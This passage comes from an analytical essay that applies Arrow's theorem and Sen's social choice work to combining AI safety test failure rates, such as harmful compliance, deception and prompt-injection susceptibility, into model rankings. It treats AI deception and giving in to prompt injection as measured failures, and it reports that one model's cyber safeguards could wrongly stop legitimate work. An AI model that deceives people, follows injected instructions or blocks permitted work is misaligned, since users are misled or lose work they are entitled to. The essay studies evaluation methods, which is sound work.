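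Subtracting the lowest rate affects all the models equally, so only the division matters. Before X is added, each percentage point of harmful compliance adds 1/19 to a model's total, and afterwards it adds 1/38. A safety publisher would find it hard to defend halving the weight of harmful compliance because one model has a very high rate of it.

### Does the field show how hard a test is?

The best defence of these rules is that a failure rate means little by itself. A rate of 20% is alarming if every other model complies with fewer than 1% of harmful requests, but respectable if the others all comply with about 40%, because the requests were then probably very well disguised. On this view, adding X gives evidence about the test, and a sensible rule should respond to it.

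Such evidence may show that C's developer did a good job under difficult conditions, but it doesn't make C safer. C still complies with one harmful request in five, whichever other models are on the list. Grading models relative to one another is therefore better suited to awarding developers a prize than to advising users.

Rankings based on win rates or rescaling can also change when the added model provides no evidence about how difficult the tests are. Suppose C's developer releases a near-copy of C that is one percentage point worse on every criterion, with rates of 21%, 17% and 13%. The sums of positions become 6 for C, 7 for B, 8 for A and 9 for the copy, so C moves from a tie into the lead.

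There is something to the defence when a rule can use only rankings. If ten models stand between A and B on deception, A and B are probably far apart, and a rule that counts positions picks up some of that difference. But a publisher with failure rates doesn't need such an indirect clue, because the table already shows that A deceives people 20 percentage points more often than B does. (Arrow's independence would forbid using that gap as well, which is a separate demand from ignoring third models.)

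A publisher can also keep rescaling but freeze the reference set, choosing some models once and rescaling every later model against their lowest and highest rates. With A, B and C as the reference set, X gets a total of 3.25 and comes last, and the others stay in the order B, C, A however many models arrive afterwards. If the reference set had included X as well, the frozen order would have been C, B, A. Freezing stops new models from reordering the old ones, but the choice of reference models then determines how much each criterion counts, and nobody has argued that the weights should be 1/19 or 1/38.

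HELM Capabilities avoided this by using the ends of the scale. One of its tests gives scores from 1 to 10, and Xu and colleagues mapped 1 to 0 and 10 to 1, whatever the models had scored. Failure rates also have fixed ends, at 0% and 100%. Using them makes a percentage point count equally on every criterion. That is also a choice, but at least a publisher can state it and others can dispute it.

### Rankings from votes

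LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It ranks the models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the votes. This gives each AI model a single score and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Each score depends on votes against every opponent, so the presence of a third model can affect the order of two others.

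The predicted odds can be wrong for similar models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied 1.8 million votes from the site in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. The scores gave yi-large-preview a 55% chance of beating its close relative yi-large, but it won 65% of their 229 direct contests that weren't ties. In general, votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The assumption that failed, Luce's choice axiom, is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it is a claim about how people choose, while Arrow's condition is a requirement for rules.

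LMArena has few votes for any one pair of models, so it is useful there to also consider how each model did against others. Safety evaluators can usually run every model through every test, so they have less reason to let a third model's results affect how two models rank against each other.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious objection to independence. It describes two populations of users who compare six models. In the first, 60% of users rank the models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The second consists of ten equal groups with varied tastes. All ten groups rank model 6 fourth, and each group's favourite is model 1, 2 or 3. The two populations split 60 to 40 in the same direction on every pair of models.

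A rule that meets independence must rank two models using only how each user compares them. If it also treats all users alike, only the 60–40 split matters, so it must rank the models identically for both populations. A top three of models 1, 2 and 3 gives everyone in the varied population their favourite, but leaves 40% of users in the divided population with the three models they like least.

Haghtalab and colleagues use a condition called *local stability* to rule this out. For every number *k*, no more than 1/*k* of users may prefer the same outside model to every model in the top *k*. The top three above violate it, because 40% is more than a third. Despite its name, the condition isn't about whether new models disturb the order. In a simulation based on LMArena data, Haghtalab and colleagues found that the Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four and top five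 when users who asked similar questions had similar tastes, but never when those users' tastes varied widely. The users were simulated, so it is unclear how many real users the ranking shuts out.

This is a good argument about people, who may each need a different model, but it applies poorly to safety criteria. A user who finds no suitable model in the top three has a complaint, but a criterion such as prompt injection can't be wronged. People harmed by prompt injection do have a complaint, and its strength depends on how badly the attacks hurt them, which the share of criteria on their side doesn't measure. So the case for ignoring third models still holds for a safety ranking.

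### One criterion above the rest

Non-dictatorship is the least controversial of Arrow's conditions in politics, where a dictator makes everyone else's wishes irrelevant. In a safety ranking, a dictator would be a single criterion that overrides the others, which may be acceptable. If one kind of failure could kill thousands of people, a publisher may not want good results on milder criteria to make up for a high risk of it.

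A release decision in 2026 gave a single category of risk something like this role. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

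The rating made stronger safeguards compulsory during development and before release. Two days later OpenAI released the model with strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). These protections could mistakenly slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, as Axios noted in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The rating in one category therefore determined the terms of the release but didn't prevent it.

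That is still much less power than Arrow's dictator has. OpenAI was judging one model's capabilities, not ranking several models by failure rate. More importantly, the cyber category decided the result because the model had crossed a threshold, whereas Arrow's dictator decides every comparison, however small the difference. If harmful compliance is the dictator in the running example, the order is A, B, C. If B's rate were 1.1% instead of 4%, A would still come first, by a tenth of a percentage point, although A deceives people three times as often as B.

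That makes dictatorship a fault in safety too, even when the dictator is the most serious criterion. The obvious repair is to ignore small differences. A publisher might say that harmful compliance decides unless two models are within two percentage points of each other, in which case deception decides. Try that rule on three new invented models:

| Criterion | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 1% | 2.5% | 4% |
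| Deception | 30% | 20% | 10% |

P and Q are within two points on harmful compliance, so their deception scores determine the order, and Q ranks above P. R ranks above Q for the same reason. But P and R are three points apart on harmful compliance, so that criterion determines their order, and P ranks above R. The rule has produced a cycle with only two criteria. The psychologist Amos Tversky described this kind of rule in 1969 and showed that people's choices sometimes form similar cycles.

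A fixed threshold avoids the cycle. If the publisher puts every model with a harmful compliance rate above 5% below every model under 5%, and ranks by deception within each group, the result is always transitive. This rule has no dictator, since deception can override harmful compliance within a group. It also resembles OpenAI's framework. But it can't be applied from rankings alone, because a model in second place may have a rate of 1.1% or 40%.

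The non-dictatorship condition is therefore worth keeping, but it excludes very little. If harmful compliance decides the order of every pair of models except one, the rule has no dictator in Arrow's sense. Even a criterion that is a dictator might often leave models tied, because many could score exactly 0% on the catastrophic test, and the next criterion would then decide their order. A publisher who worries about catastrophe has to think about where one criterion should overrule the others, and non-dictatorship doesn't help with that.

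### Leaving some models unranked

The last option is to give up the complete and transitive ranking. The simplest way is to rank one model above another only if it has a lower rate on every criterion, and otherwise leave the pair unranked. This dominance rule meets all the other conditions. In the running example, it leaves A, B and C unranked. With X added, it ranks C above X and leaves the other five pairs unranked.

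The number of pairs of models the rule can rank depends on the number of criteria. Three unrelated criteria put two models in the same order a quarter of the time, so the rule would rank about 48 of the 190 pairs in a list of 20 models. With ten unrelated criteria, the chance falls to 1 in 512, and the publisher should expect to rank fewer than one pair. Real criteria that partly agree would let the rule rank more pairs, but each added criterion would still reduce the number.

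Incomplete rankings are attractive because a complete one forces the publisher to rank models even with almost no evidence. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) tested several arenas where people vote on pairs of AI models. In one, removing three specifically chosen votes, 0.005% of the total, swapped the models in fifth and sixth place.

LMArena responds to this by showing a tie when the margins of error of two models overlap. These ties aren't transitive. If three models have failure rates of 1–5%, 4–8% and 7–11%, allowing for error, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first is clearly better than the third. "Ranks above" is still transitive, so the ranking contains no cycles, but it fails Arrow's full requirement, under which the first and third models would also have to tie.

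One might hope that the impossibility disappears once ties can behave like this. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that very little changes. Take a rule that handles every profile of at least three models and finitely many criteria, meets weak Pareto and independence, and compares every pair. Suppose that "ranks above" is transitive, but ties need not be. Then there is exactly one group of criteria, the *oligarchy*, with two powers:

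- If a model has a lower rate than another on every criterion in the group, it ranks above the other, whatever the remaining criteria show.
- If a model has a lower rate than another on even one criterion in the group, the other can't rank above it. Each member has a veto.

A dictator is an oligarchy with one member. John Weymark proved a similar result in 1984 for rules that may leave pairs unranked, as long as their comparisons are fully transitive. In his version, if two members of the oligarchy disagree about a pair of models, the rule must leave the pair unranked and can't declare a tie.

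The running example shows where the oligarchy comes from. Suppose a model always ranks above another if it does better on both harmful compliance and prompt injection, or on both harmful compliance and deception. If A does better than B on the first pair and B does better than C on the second, A must rank above C, even if A does better than C only on harmful compliance. So when two groups of criteria can each settle a comparison, the criteria they share can settle one too. Repeating this step leaves one smallest group, the oligarchy.

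With three criteria, a publisher who accepts the other conditions has these choices:

| Members of the oligarchy | Result for A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | A above B, B above C |
| Harmful compliance and deception | B above C, nothing else settled |
| Harmful compliance and prompt injection | A above B, nothing else settled |
| Deception and prompt injection | C above A, nothing else settled |
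| All three | Nothing settled |

(The single member could also be deception or prompt injection.) If the oligarchy has two members, the third criterion can't change the ranking when the other two agree. In the second row, B would rank above C even if B gave in to every prompt injection. A safety publisher presumably cares about everything it tests for, so the only oligarchy that is easy to justify includes every criterion, and that leaves little more than dominance.

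Giving every criterion a veto makes sense for some decisions. Before replacing a model with its next version, a developer may want to be sure that no kind of failure has become more common. A veto is much less useful for ranking 20 models from different developers, because one model will almost always do worse than another on at least one criterion.

A publisher could relax the requirement once more and ask only that the ranking contain no cycles, so that "ranks above" needn't be transitive either. The publisher can then let a large majority of criteria decide, ranking one model above another when at least *q* of *n* criteria favour it. A cycle of *k* models has *k* links, each of which needs the support of at least *q* criteria, so the cycle needs at least *kq* supports in total. But each criterion can support at most *k* − 1 of the links, because its own order can't be circular. The *n*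 criteria can therefore provide at most *n*(*k* − 1) supports, and no cycle of *k* models can occur if *kq* > *n*(*k* − 1).

With three models and ten criteria, requiring seven of the ten criteria to agree is enough to rule out cycles, since 3 × 7 = 21 is more than 10 × 2 = 20. With five models the publisher needs nine of the ten, and with ten or more models, all ten. With three models and three criteria, as in the running example, only unanimity rules out cycles, so A, B and C stay unranked.

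## Does it help that failure rates are numbers and not just rankings?

The drawbacks of giving up Arrow's conditions apply to rules that use only rankings. A safety publisher also has failure rates, so an obvious way around Arrow's theorem is to use them.

Numbers alone are not enough. They help only if the publisher can also compare them from one criterion to another.

### What Arrow left out

In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) traced Arrow's reliance on rankings to an older dispute among economists. Followers of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had judged policies by adding up everyone's gains and losses. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others persuaded the profession that such sums had no scientific basis, because nobody can measure two people's feelings on one scale. Economists then tried to work with each person's ranking alone, and Arrow followed them.

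The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example of what this leaves out. Peter is very rich, Paul is very poor, and a reform would move a little of Peter's money to Paul. Paul wants the reform and Peter doesn't. Now suppose Paul is the rich one and Peter the poor one, but the reform is the same. Each man still prefers to have more money, so the ballots don't change, although most people would judge the two reforms very differently. Knowing how strongly each man feels, relative to his own other preferences, might not distinguish the two cases either. To do that, someone has to say which man is worse off.

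Sen thought that people can often make such comparisons. Few would doubt that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even without an exact scale of feelings. Sen argued that Arrow's framework allows only rules that work like voting. These rules suit elections and committees, but judging how well a society is doing requires information that ballots don't contain.

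Ranking models for safety is more like the second task, since evaluators are measuring deception and harmful compliance, not trying to respect anyone's wishes. Robbins's worry about other minds doesn't carry over directly, because a failure rate is calculated from trials that other people can repeat. However, a percentage point may not mean the same thing on two different tests. Okasha considered Sen's approach the most promising way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result when choosing between scientific theories.

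### From rankings to scores

Arrow's rule takes a list of rankings. In his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, Sen replaced the rankings with a number for every person and every option, and his rule turns this table of numbers into one ranking. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, writes each number as u(x, i), the utility of person *i* in option *x*. For safety scores, *x* is a model, *i* is a criterion and u(x, i) is a failure rate, so u(B, deception) = 10%. Lower failure rates are better, whereas higher utilities are better, but this difference doesn't affect the argument.

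Failure rates still allow every rule that uses rankings, because a rule can ignore everything about the numbers except their order. They also allow rules that Arrow's framework excludes, such as averaging. In the running example, the average failure rate is 17% for A, 14% for B and 16% for C, which gives the order B, C, A.

Most of Arrow's conditions need only small changes. Unrestricted domain, for example, now means that the rule must produce a ranking for every possible table of scores. Independence of irrelevant alternatives needs more care, because it combines two demands:

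- *Pair-only.* The overall order of two models depends only on the scores of those two models. If A and B have the same failure rates in two tables, the rule must order them the same way in both, whatever C's rates are.
- *Order-only.* The overall ranking depends only on how each criterion orders the models. If every criterion orders the models the same way in two tables, the rule must give the same ranking for both, whatever the sizes of the gaps.

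When the input consists of rankings, every rule is order-only, so the demand is easy to overlook. With scores as the input, a rule can meet either demand without the other:

| Rule | Pair-only? | Order-only? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority counting | Yes | Yes |
| Adding up positions | No | Yes |
| Averaging failure rates | Yes | No |
| Rescaling to the observed range, then adding | No | No |

Sen's escape keeps pair-only and drops order-only, so it compares two models using only their own results, but it can use their failure rates as well as their order. The argument for pair-only was that a third model shouldn't change the recommendation a hospital gets when choosing between A and B. That is no reason for the hospital to ignore that A deceives people three times as often as B.

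An order-only rule can also be hard to defend to a developer. Suppose A's developer cuts the model's deception rate from 30% to 17%. B has 10% and C has 16%, so the order on deception is still B, C, A, and all three ballots are unchanged. An order-only rule must therefore leave the overall ranking as it was. Averaging the rates gives A 12.7%, B 14% and C 16%, which moves A from last place to first.

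A pair-only rule is still heavily restricted. Suppose it also handles every table and ranks two models level if they have identical rates on every criterion. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives a theorem that such a rule amounts to one fixed ordering of all possible lists of scores. In the running example, A becomes the list (1, 30, 20) and B becomes (4, 10, 28). Their ranking can't depend on the models' names or on the other models in the table.

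### How much does a number mean?

Numbers can seem to contain more information than they do. A day at 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as warm as a day at 10, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the same days are at 68 and 50 degrees, so a rule that depended on the ratio of the two temperatures would give different answers in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Social choice theorists exclude such rules with *invariance requirements*, under which the overall ranking must stay the same when somebody re-expresses the scores in an equally good way. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, described such conditions as making a type of information "inadmissible".

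Let φᵢ be a function that re-expresses the scores on criterion *i*. An invariance requirement specifies which functions are permitted. For every table, the rule must give the same ranking from the original scores u(x, i) as from the re-expressed scores φᵢ(u(x, i)). Two such requirements matter here.

- *Ordinal scores without comparability.* Each φᵢ can be any increasing function, and different criteria can have different functions. This requirement is the same as order-only.
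- *Cardinal scores without comparability.* Each φᵢ has the form φᵢ(s) = aᵢs + bᵢ, where aᵢ is positive. The number aᵢ stretches or shrinks the scale and bᵢ shifts it. Each criterion can have its own stretch and its own shift.

Cardinal scores contain more information than ordinal ones. On deception, B, C and A have failure rates of 10%, 16% and 30%, so a publisher knows that C is closer to B than to A, which a ranking doesn't show. The gap between C and A is 14 points and the gap between B and C is 6, a ratio of about 2.3. Multiplying all the rates by a positive constant or adding a constant to them leaves this ratio unchanged. Squaring them keeps the models in the same order but gives 100, 256 and 900, with gaps of 644 and 156, a ratio of about 4.1.

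"Without comparability" means that each measure can be rescaled separately. A publisher can divide every deception score by 20, which shrinks the gap between A and B from 20 to 1, or multiply them by 50, which widens it to 1,000, while leaving the gap of 3 on harmful compliance unchanged. If all these versions are equally good, it makes no sense to ask whether B's lead on deception is larger than A's lead on harmful compliance.

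Averaging doesn't meet the cardinal requirement. If somebody reports harmful compliance in failures per thousand trials and leaves the other rows in failures per hundred, the rates for harmful compliance become 10, 40 and 200, and the totals become 60 for A, 78 for B and 228 for C. The order changes from B, C, A to A, B, C. Nobody would mix units so openly, but a publisher who accepts the cardinal requirement has to treat all choices of units as equally arbitrary, including percentages on every row.

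Roberts expresses the same idea by sorting all possible tables into classes. Tables in one class carry the same information, so a rule must give them all the same ranking. (This requires the permitted functions to include leaving the scores alone, undoing any permitted change and making one permitted change after another.) The ordinal classes are larger than the cardinal ones, because every stretch and shift is an increasing function but some increasing functions, such as squaring, aren't stretches and shifts. Larger classes make the requirement harder to meet, so we would expect the cardinal requirement to allow more rules.

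### Why the scores turn back into rankings

Having numbers does not help if the rule ranks each pair of models using only those two models' scores. Sen proved in his 1970 book that Arrow's impossibility still holds when cardinal scores that can't be compared across voters replace the rankings.

Roberts gives the intuition. Cardinal scores add information about the relative sizes of gaps on one criterion, and comparing two gaps takes at least three models. A pair-only rule orders two models without using a third model's scores. It therefore has only two numbers per criterion, on a scale with an arbitrary zero and unit, so it can use only which number is lower.

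The proof shows that, for any two models, a stretch and shift can imitate any increasing function. Take one criterion on which the two models score *u* and *v*, and let φ be an increasing function. If *u* and *v* differ, Blackorby and Bossert choose

a = (φ(v) − φ(u)) / (v − u)

b = (v·φ(u) − u·φ(v)) / (v − u)

The stretch *a* is positive because φ is increasing, and multiplying out shows that au + b = φ(u) and av + b = φ(v). If *u* and *v* are equal, a = 1 and b = φ(u) − u work.

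Suppose we compare A with B on deception and φ is squaring, so A's 30 should become 900 and B's 10 should become 100. The formulas give a = 40 and b = −300, which work for both models, since 40 × 30 − 300 = 900 and 40 × 10 − 300 = 100. They don't work for C, because squaring turns its 16 into 256, but the stretch and shift turn it into 340.

Pair-only makes the mismatch irrelevant. The proof compares three tables: the original, one with the deception row squared, and one with the deception row stretched by multiplying it by 40 and subtracting 300. The cardinal requirement makes the rule rank A and B the same way in the original and stretched tables. The stretched and squared tables have the same scores for A and B, so pair-only makes the rule rank them the same way in those two tables. Squaring the deception row therefore can't affect the order of A and B.

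The same argument works for the other pairs, with different numbers. For B against C, the stretch is 26 and the shift is −160. It also works for any increasing function on any criterion, so a rule that is pair-only and meets the cardinal requirement is also order-only. Such a rule therefore satisfies Arrow's original condition, even though its input is a table of numbers.

The consequences for A and B are severe, as a second table shows.

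| Criterion | A | B | A, restated | B, restated | Stretch and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 1 | 4 | 10 | 70 | 20s − 10 |
| Deception | 30 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 0.05s + 9.5 |
| Prompt injection | 20 | 28 | 20 | 60 | 5s − 80 |

With the original rates, many people would put B above A, because B's 20-point lead on deception seems to outweigh its deficits of 3 and 8 points. With the restated rates, hardly anyone would, because B complies with 70% of harmful requests and gives in to 60% of prompt injections, and its only advantage is one point on deception. A rule that is pair-only and meets the cardinal requirement must still order A and B the same way in both cases.

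The conclusion is the same even if every restated score must be a possible failure rate. The stretch for harmful compliance turns C's 20% into 390%, which isn't possible. But under pair-only, C has no effect on the order of A and B, so we can replace C's rates with copies of A's before stretching anything. Every restated number is then a possible percentage.

A better objection is that a failure rate of zero isn't arbitrary. The proof needs to shift scores as well as stretch them, since multiplication alone can't turn 30 and 10 into 11 and 10. This proof therefore doesn't work on a ratio scale, which has a real zero. So failure rates may carry more information than cardinal scores do, but the extra information comes from what the tests measure, not from writing the results as numbers.

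### How one criterion ends up deciding everything

Blackorby and Bossert's version of the result adds a condition called continuity, which means that small changes in scores don't cause large changes in the ranking. The only orderings that meet continuity, weak Pareto and the cardinal requirement follow a single criterion and rank two models equally when they tie on it. Replacing the cardinal requirement with the ordinal one leaves exactly the same orderings. In the running example, the publisher could choose only A, B, C (harmful compliance); B, C, A (deception); or C, A, B (prompt injection). Without continuity, the other criteria could break ties.

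If the rule must also treat all criteria alike, no ordering satisfies all the conditions. Economists call this requirement anonymity and defend it as fairness between people. A safety publisher may not want it, since some kinds of failure matter more than others. But the impossibility remains even if the publisher requires only that no criterion be a dictator.

With three criteria, the proof in the first section went from a pair of criteria down to one. A longer list shrinks in the same way. Call a group of criteria *decisive* if a model that does better on every criterion in the group always ranks higher, whatever the remaining criteria show. By weak Pareto, the group of all criteria is decisive. Now split any decisive group into two halves, and suppose the criteria order three models like this:

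| Criteria | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| One half of the group | A, B, C |
| The other half of the group | B, C, A |
| Criteria outside the group | C, A, B |

Both halves of the group put B above C, so B must rank above C overall. As in the first section, if A ranks above C, the half with the order A, B, C has got its way against the other half. If not, B ranks above A, and the half with the order B, C, A has got its way.

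Since the rule is order-only and pair-only, a half that prevails once must prevail in every table where each criterion ranks those two models in the same order as before. This holds even if the half favors its model by only a tenth of a point and the other criteria each favor the other model by 90 points. The argument from the first section, which uses a third model to extend a victory from one pair to all pairs, then shows that the half is decisive.

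A decisive set of ten criteria therefore shrinks to at most five, then three, two and one. After at most four rounds, a single criterion is decisive, which makes it a dictator.

Comparable scores would stop the argument sketched here. If a rule can weigh the gap on one criterion against the gap on another, it can let a group of criteria prevail when its lead is large and lose when its lead is tiny. A group that decides one comparison between models then doesn't necessarily decide the others, so the argument no longer forces the group to shrink to a single criterion.

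### Averages and Arrow's theorem

Averaging the failure rates is one way to avoid the impossibility. It gives a ranking for every table of rates, and the ranking is transitive because averages are numbers. If one model has a lower rate than another on every criterion, its average is lower too. The ranking of A and B also doesn't depend on C's rates, since they don't enter into the averages of A and B.

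No criterion is a dictator either. In the running example, harmful compliance and prompt injection both rank A above B, but the average ranks B above A. After A's developer cuts the model's deception rate to 17%, deception still ranks B above A, but the average ranks A above B.

This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, which covers rules that turn rankings into a ranking. Cutting A's deception rate to 17% changed the order of the averages without changing any ballot, so the average depends on more than the ballots. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't show that every average of failure rates is incoherent.

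An average of failure rates escapes the theorem because it treats a percentage point of deception as exactly as bad as a percentage point of harmful compliance, not simply because it uses numbers. A publisher has to be able to defend that equivalence. Sen noted that comparing levels, without comparing differences, is enough to remove the impossibility. For example, a publisher can rank each model by its worst failure rate, which only requires being able to say that 30% deception is worse than 28% prompt injection.

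Some publishers hope to avoid comparisons by rescaling each criterion to the range of the models on the list. This method meets the cardinal requirement, because stretching or shifting a row doesn't change where a model lies between the lowest and highest rates, but it violates pair-only. With all three models on the list, B was ahead of A.

If C is removed, the better of the two remaining models on each criterion gets 0 and the worse gets 1, whatever the gap between them. A does better on two criteria, so its total is 1 and B's is 2, and A is now ahead. The method has become majority counting, and the 20-point gap on deception counts no more than the 3-point gap on harmful compliance.

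Freezing the reference models restores the pair-only property, but only by fixing how bad each kind of failure is relative to the others. If A, B and C are the permanent reference set, the publisher treats 19 points of harmful compliance, 20 points of deception and 16 points of prompt injection as equally bad.

Roberts distinguishes two reasons for refusing to compare. The comparison may be meaningless, as Robbins believed about feelings, or it may be meaningful but nobody has the information yet, in which case researchers can look for ways to estimate it. An evaluator who declines to say whether 20 points of deception are worse than 3 points of harmful compliance could have either reason. If the comparison is meaningless, no study could help, and any pair-only rule that respects the cardinal requirement is subject to the impossibility result. If the evaluator merely doesn't know how much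 harm each kind of failure does, the theorem gives the publisher a reason to find out.

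## Does 5% failure on one test mean the same as 5% on another?

Averaging failure rates avoids Arrow's theorem by treating a percentage point as equally bad on every test. Percentages make that look natural, because 5% always means 5 in 100. But people can mean three different things when they call two failure rates comparable:

- *Same unit.* Both rates are shares of trials, so 5% means 5 failures in every 100 trials on either test.
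- *Same difficulty.* The tests are equally hard to pass, so 5% is as good a result on one as on the other.
- *Same importance.* A failure on one test matters as much as a failure on the other.

All failure rates have the same unit, but the failures may not be equally important. Suppose a model helps with 5 out of 100 dangerous requests on one test and, on another, falsely claims in 5 out of 100 trials that it double-checked a train timetable. Both rates are 5%, but hardly anyone would call the results equally bad.

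Two tests can differ in difficulty even when both report a failure rate. This is easy to miss because difficulty depends on which trials the evaluators chose, and a table of failure rates doesn't show them.

### Adding easy trials

Suppose the deception test in the running example has 100 trials, of which A fails 30, B fails 10 and C fails 16. The evaluators then add 100 easy trials that every model passes. Each model still fails the same number of trials, but now out of 200, so the deception rates halve to 15%, 5% and 8%.

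| Sum of the three rates | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original deception test | 1 + 30 + 20 = 51 | 4 + 10 + 28 = 42 | 20 + 16 + 12 = 48 | B, C, A |
| With 100 easy trials added | 1 + 15 + 20 = 36 | 4 + 5 + 28 = 37 | 20 + 8 + 12 = 40 | A, B, C |

The order by average is the same, since each average is the sum divided by three. A moves from last place to first, although all three models behave as they did before. A smaller addition of 28 easy trials is enough to put A ahead of C, and adding 82 puts it ahead of B as well.

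This can happen without any intent to mislead. A team that wants its test to resemble everyday use will include many situations that no decent model gets wrong. A team looking for weaknesses will drop those trials because they reveal none. Both teams can honestly call their result a deception rate, since there is no correct proportion of easy trials. In an average, adding the 100 extra trials is equivalent to counting each point of the original deception rate half as much.

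Comparing failure rates instead of adding them doesn't solve the problem. If the publisher ranks models by their worst rate, the original order is C, B, A, with worst rates of 20%, 28% and 30%. After the extra trials, A's worst rate is 20%, so A ties with C for first place.

Adding easy trials doesn't change the order of the models on deception, which is still B, C, A, and A still deceives people three times as often as B. Some other changes to a test don't preserve these proportions. If the evaluators instead add 100 trials with a scoring error that marks every answer as deceptive, the rates become 65% for A, 55% for B and 58% for C, and A's rate is only about 1.2 times B's.

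### Counting several tries

Failure rates on prompt injection tests also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. The rates in the running example could be for a single try, or the evaluators could count a failure if any of 10 tries succeeds. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, all ten fail with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so the ten-try rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. If A's 20% rate is for a single try, its ten-try rate is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89.3%.

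| Tries | A | B | C | Sums with the other two criteria (A, B, C) | Order by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 28.0% | 12.0% | 51.0, 42.0, 48.0 | B, C, A |
| 2 | 36.0% | 48.2% | 22.6% | 67.0, 62.2, 58.6 | C, B, A |
| 10 | 89.3% | 96.3% | 72.1% | 120.3, 110.3, 108.1 | C, B, A |
| 11 | 91.4% | 97.3% | 75.5% | 122.4, 111.3, 111.5 | B, C, A |
| 100 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 131.0, 114.0, 136.0 | B, A, C |

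C ranks first with 10 tries and B ranks first with 11, but the only reason to choose 10 over 11 is that it is a round number. With 100 tries, every model fails almost every time, so prompt injection no longer separates the models and the other two criteria determine the order.

Counting more tries isn't a change of unit. With one try, A's rate is 8 points above C's and 8 points below B's. With ten tries, it is 17.1 points above C's and 7.0 points below B's. Stretching and shifting a scale keeps equal gaps equal, so it can't turn the single-try rates into the ten-try rates.

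The relevant failure rate depends on how many tries an attacker gets, so neither number is the true one. A single-try rate is a good guide for an assistant that stops reading a sender's emails after one suspicious message. A ten-try rate is a better guide for an agent that keeps returning to pages strangers can edit.

A publisher can't reliably convert one rate into the other, either. The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success. If every try against A succeeds in a fifth of the test's scenarios and no try succeeds in the rest, its one-try and ten-try rates are both 20%. Evaluators who want a ten-try rate have to run ten tries, and readers who compare rates from two publishers need to know how many tries each one counted.

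### Do the criteria need a common scale?

Philosophers of science have disagreed over a similar question. Okasha argued that Sen's way out of Arrow's theorem works for at least some choices between scientific theories, and gave two examples.

In Bayesian reasoning, a scientist gives each theory a probability before seeing the evidence, then multiplies that probability by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. The scientist can combine these two criteria because both are probabilities.

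Okasha's other example is the Akaike information criterion, from statistics. It gives each model of some data the score 2*k* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters and *L* is the probability of the data if the model is true. Lower scores are better. An extra parameter adds 2 to the score, so it is worth having only if it raises ln *L* by more than 1. The formula therefore fixes the trade-off between simplicity and fit.

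Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice: Okasha versus Sen*, argued that such cases are too unusual to help much. In the 1940s, biologists disagreed about whether genes were made of protein or DNA, and neither theory had parameters to count. Other criteria allow only a ranking. Lavoisier's oxygen theory was more fruitful than the phlogiston theory it replaced, but it makes no sense to ask whether that lead was larger than some other theory's lead over its rival.

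Stegenga also thought that two criteria must share a scale before anyone can compare them. If one criterion has numbers and the other only a ranking, a natural remedy is to reduce the numbers to a ranking too, but then Arrow's theorem applies again. He argued that even a criterion's numbers may be a matter of convention. Scientists often measure a theory's fit by adding up the squares of its errors, but they could just as easily add up the fourth powers.

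Stegenga's worry about mixed scales doesn't apply to the running example, because evaluators get every score by counting. It would apply if the publisher added a criterion that has no rate, such as an expert's opinion on which model is better at hiding its intentions. His point about fourth powers does apply, because single-try and ten-try rates are two ways of measuring resistance to prompt injection, just as squares and fourth powers are two ways of measuring fit.

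Okasha replied that the criteria don't need a common scale. If simplicity and fit are each measured on a ratio scale, meaning one with a real zero, a scientist can say that a new theory brings a larger percentage gain in simplicity than it loses in fit. Changing the unit on either scale doesn't affect that comparison. Okasha cited a 1997 result by the economists Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark, which shows that this much comparability is enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility as long as no score can be negative.

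Failure rates are never negative, and a rate of zero means that the model never failed, so the reply seems to fit them well. Choosing B over A quadruples harmful compliance, cuts deception by two thirds and raises prompt injection by 40%. Adding 100 easy trials to the deception test changes the rates from 30% and 10% to 15% and 5%, which is still a cut of two thirds. A rule that relies only on such proportions, for example by multiplying the three rates instead of adding them, gives the same order with or without the easy trials. (A percentage change from 0% has no meaning, which is awkward in a field where several models may never fail a test.)

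The reply doesn't help with the other changes to the tests. Choosing C over A cuts the single-try rate for prompt injection by 40%, but it cuts the ten-try rate by only 19%. The scoring error that marks 100 extra answers as deceptive reduces B's advantage over A from two thirds to 15%. A change in a test's difficulty keeps the proportions between models' rates the same only if it multiplies every model's rate by the same number.

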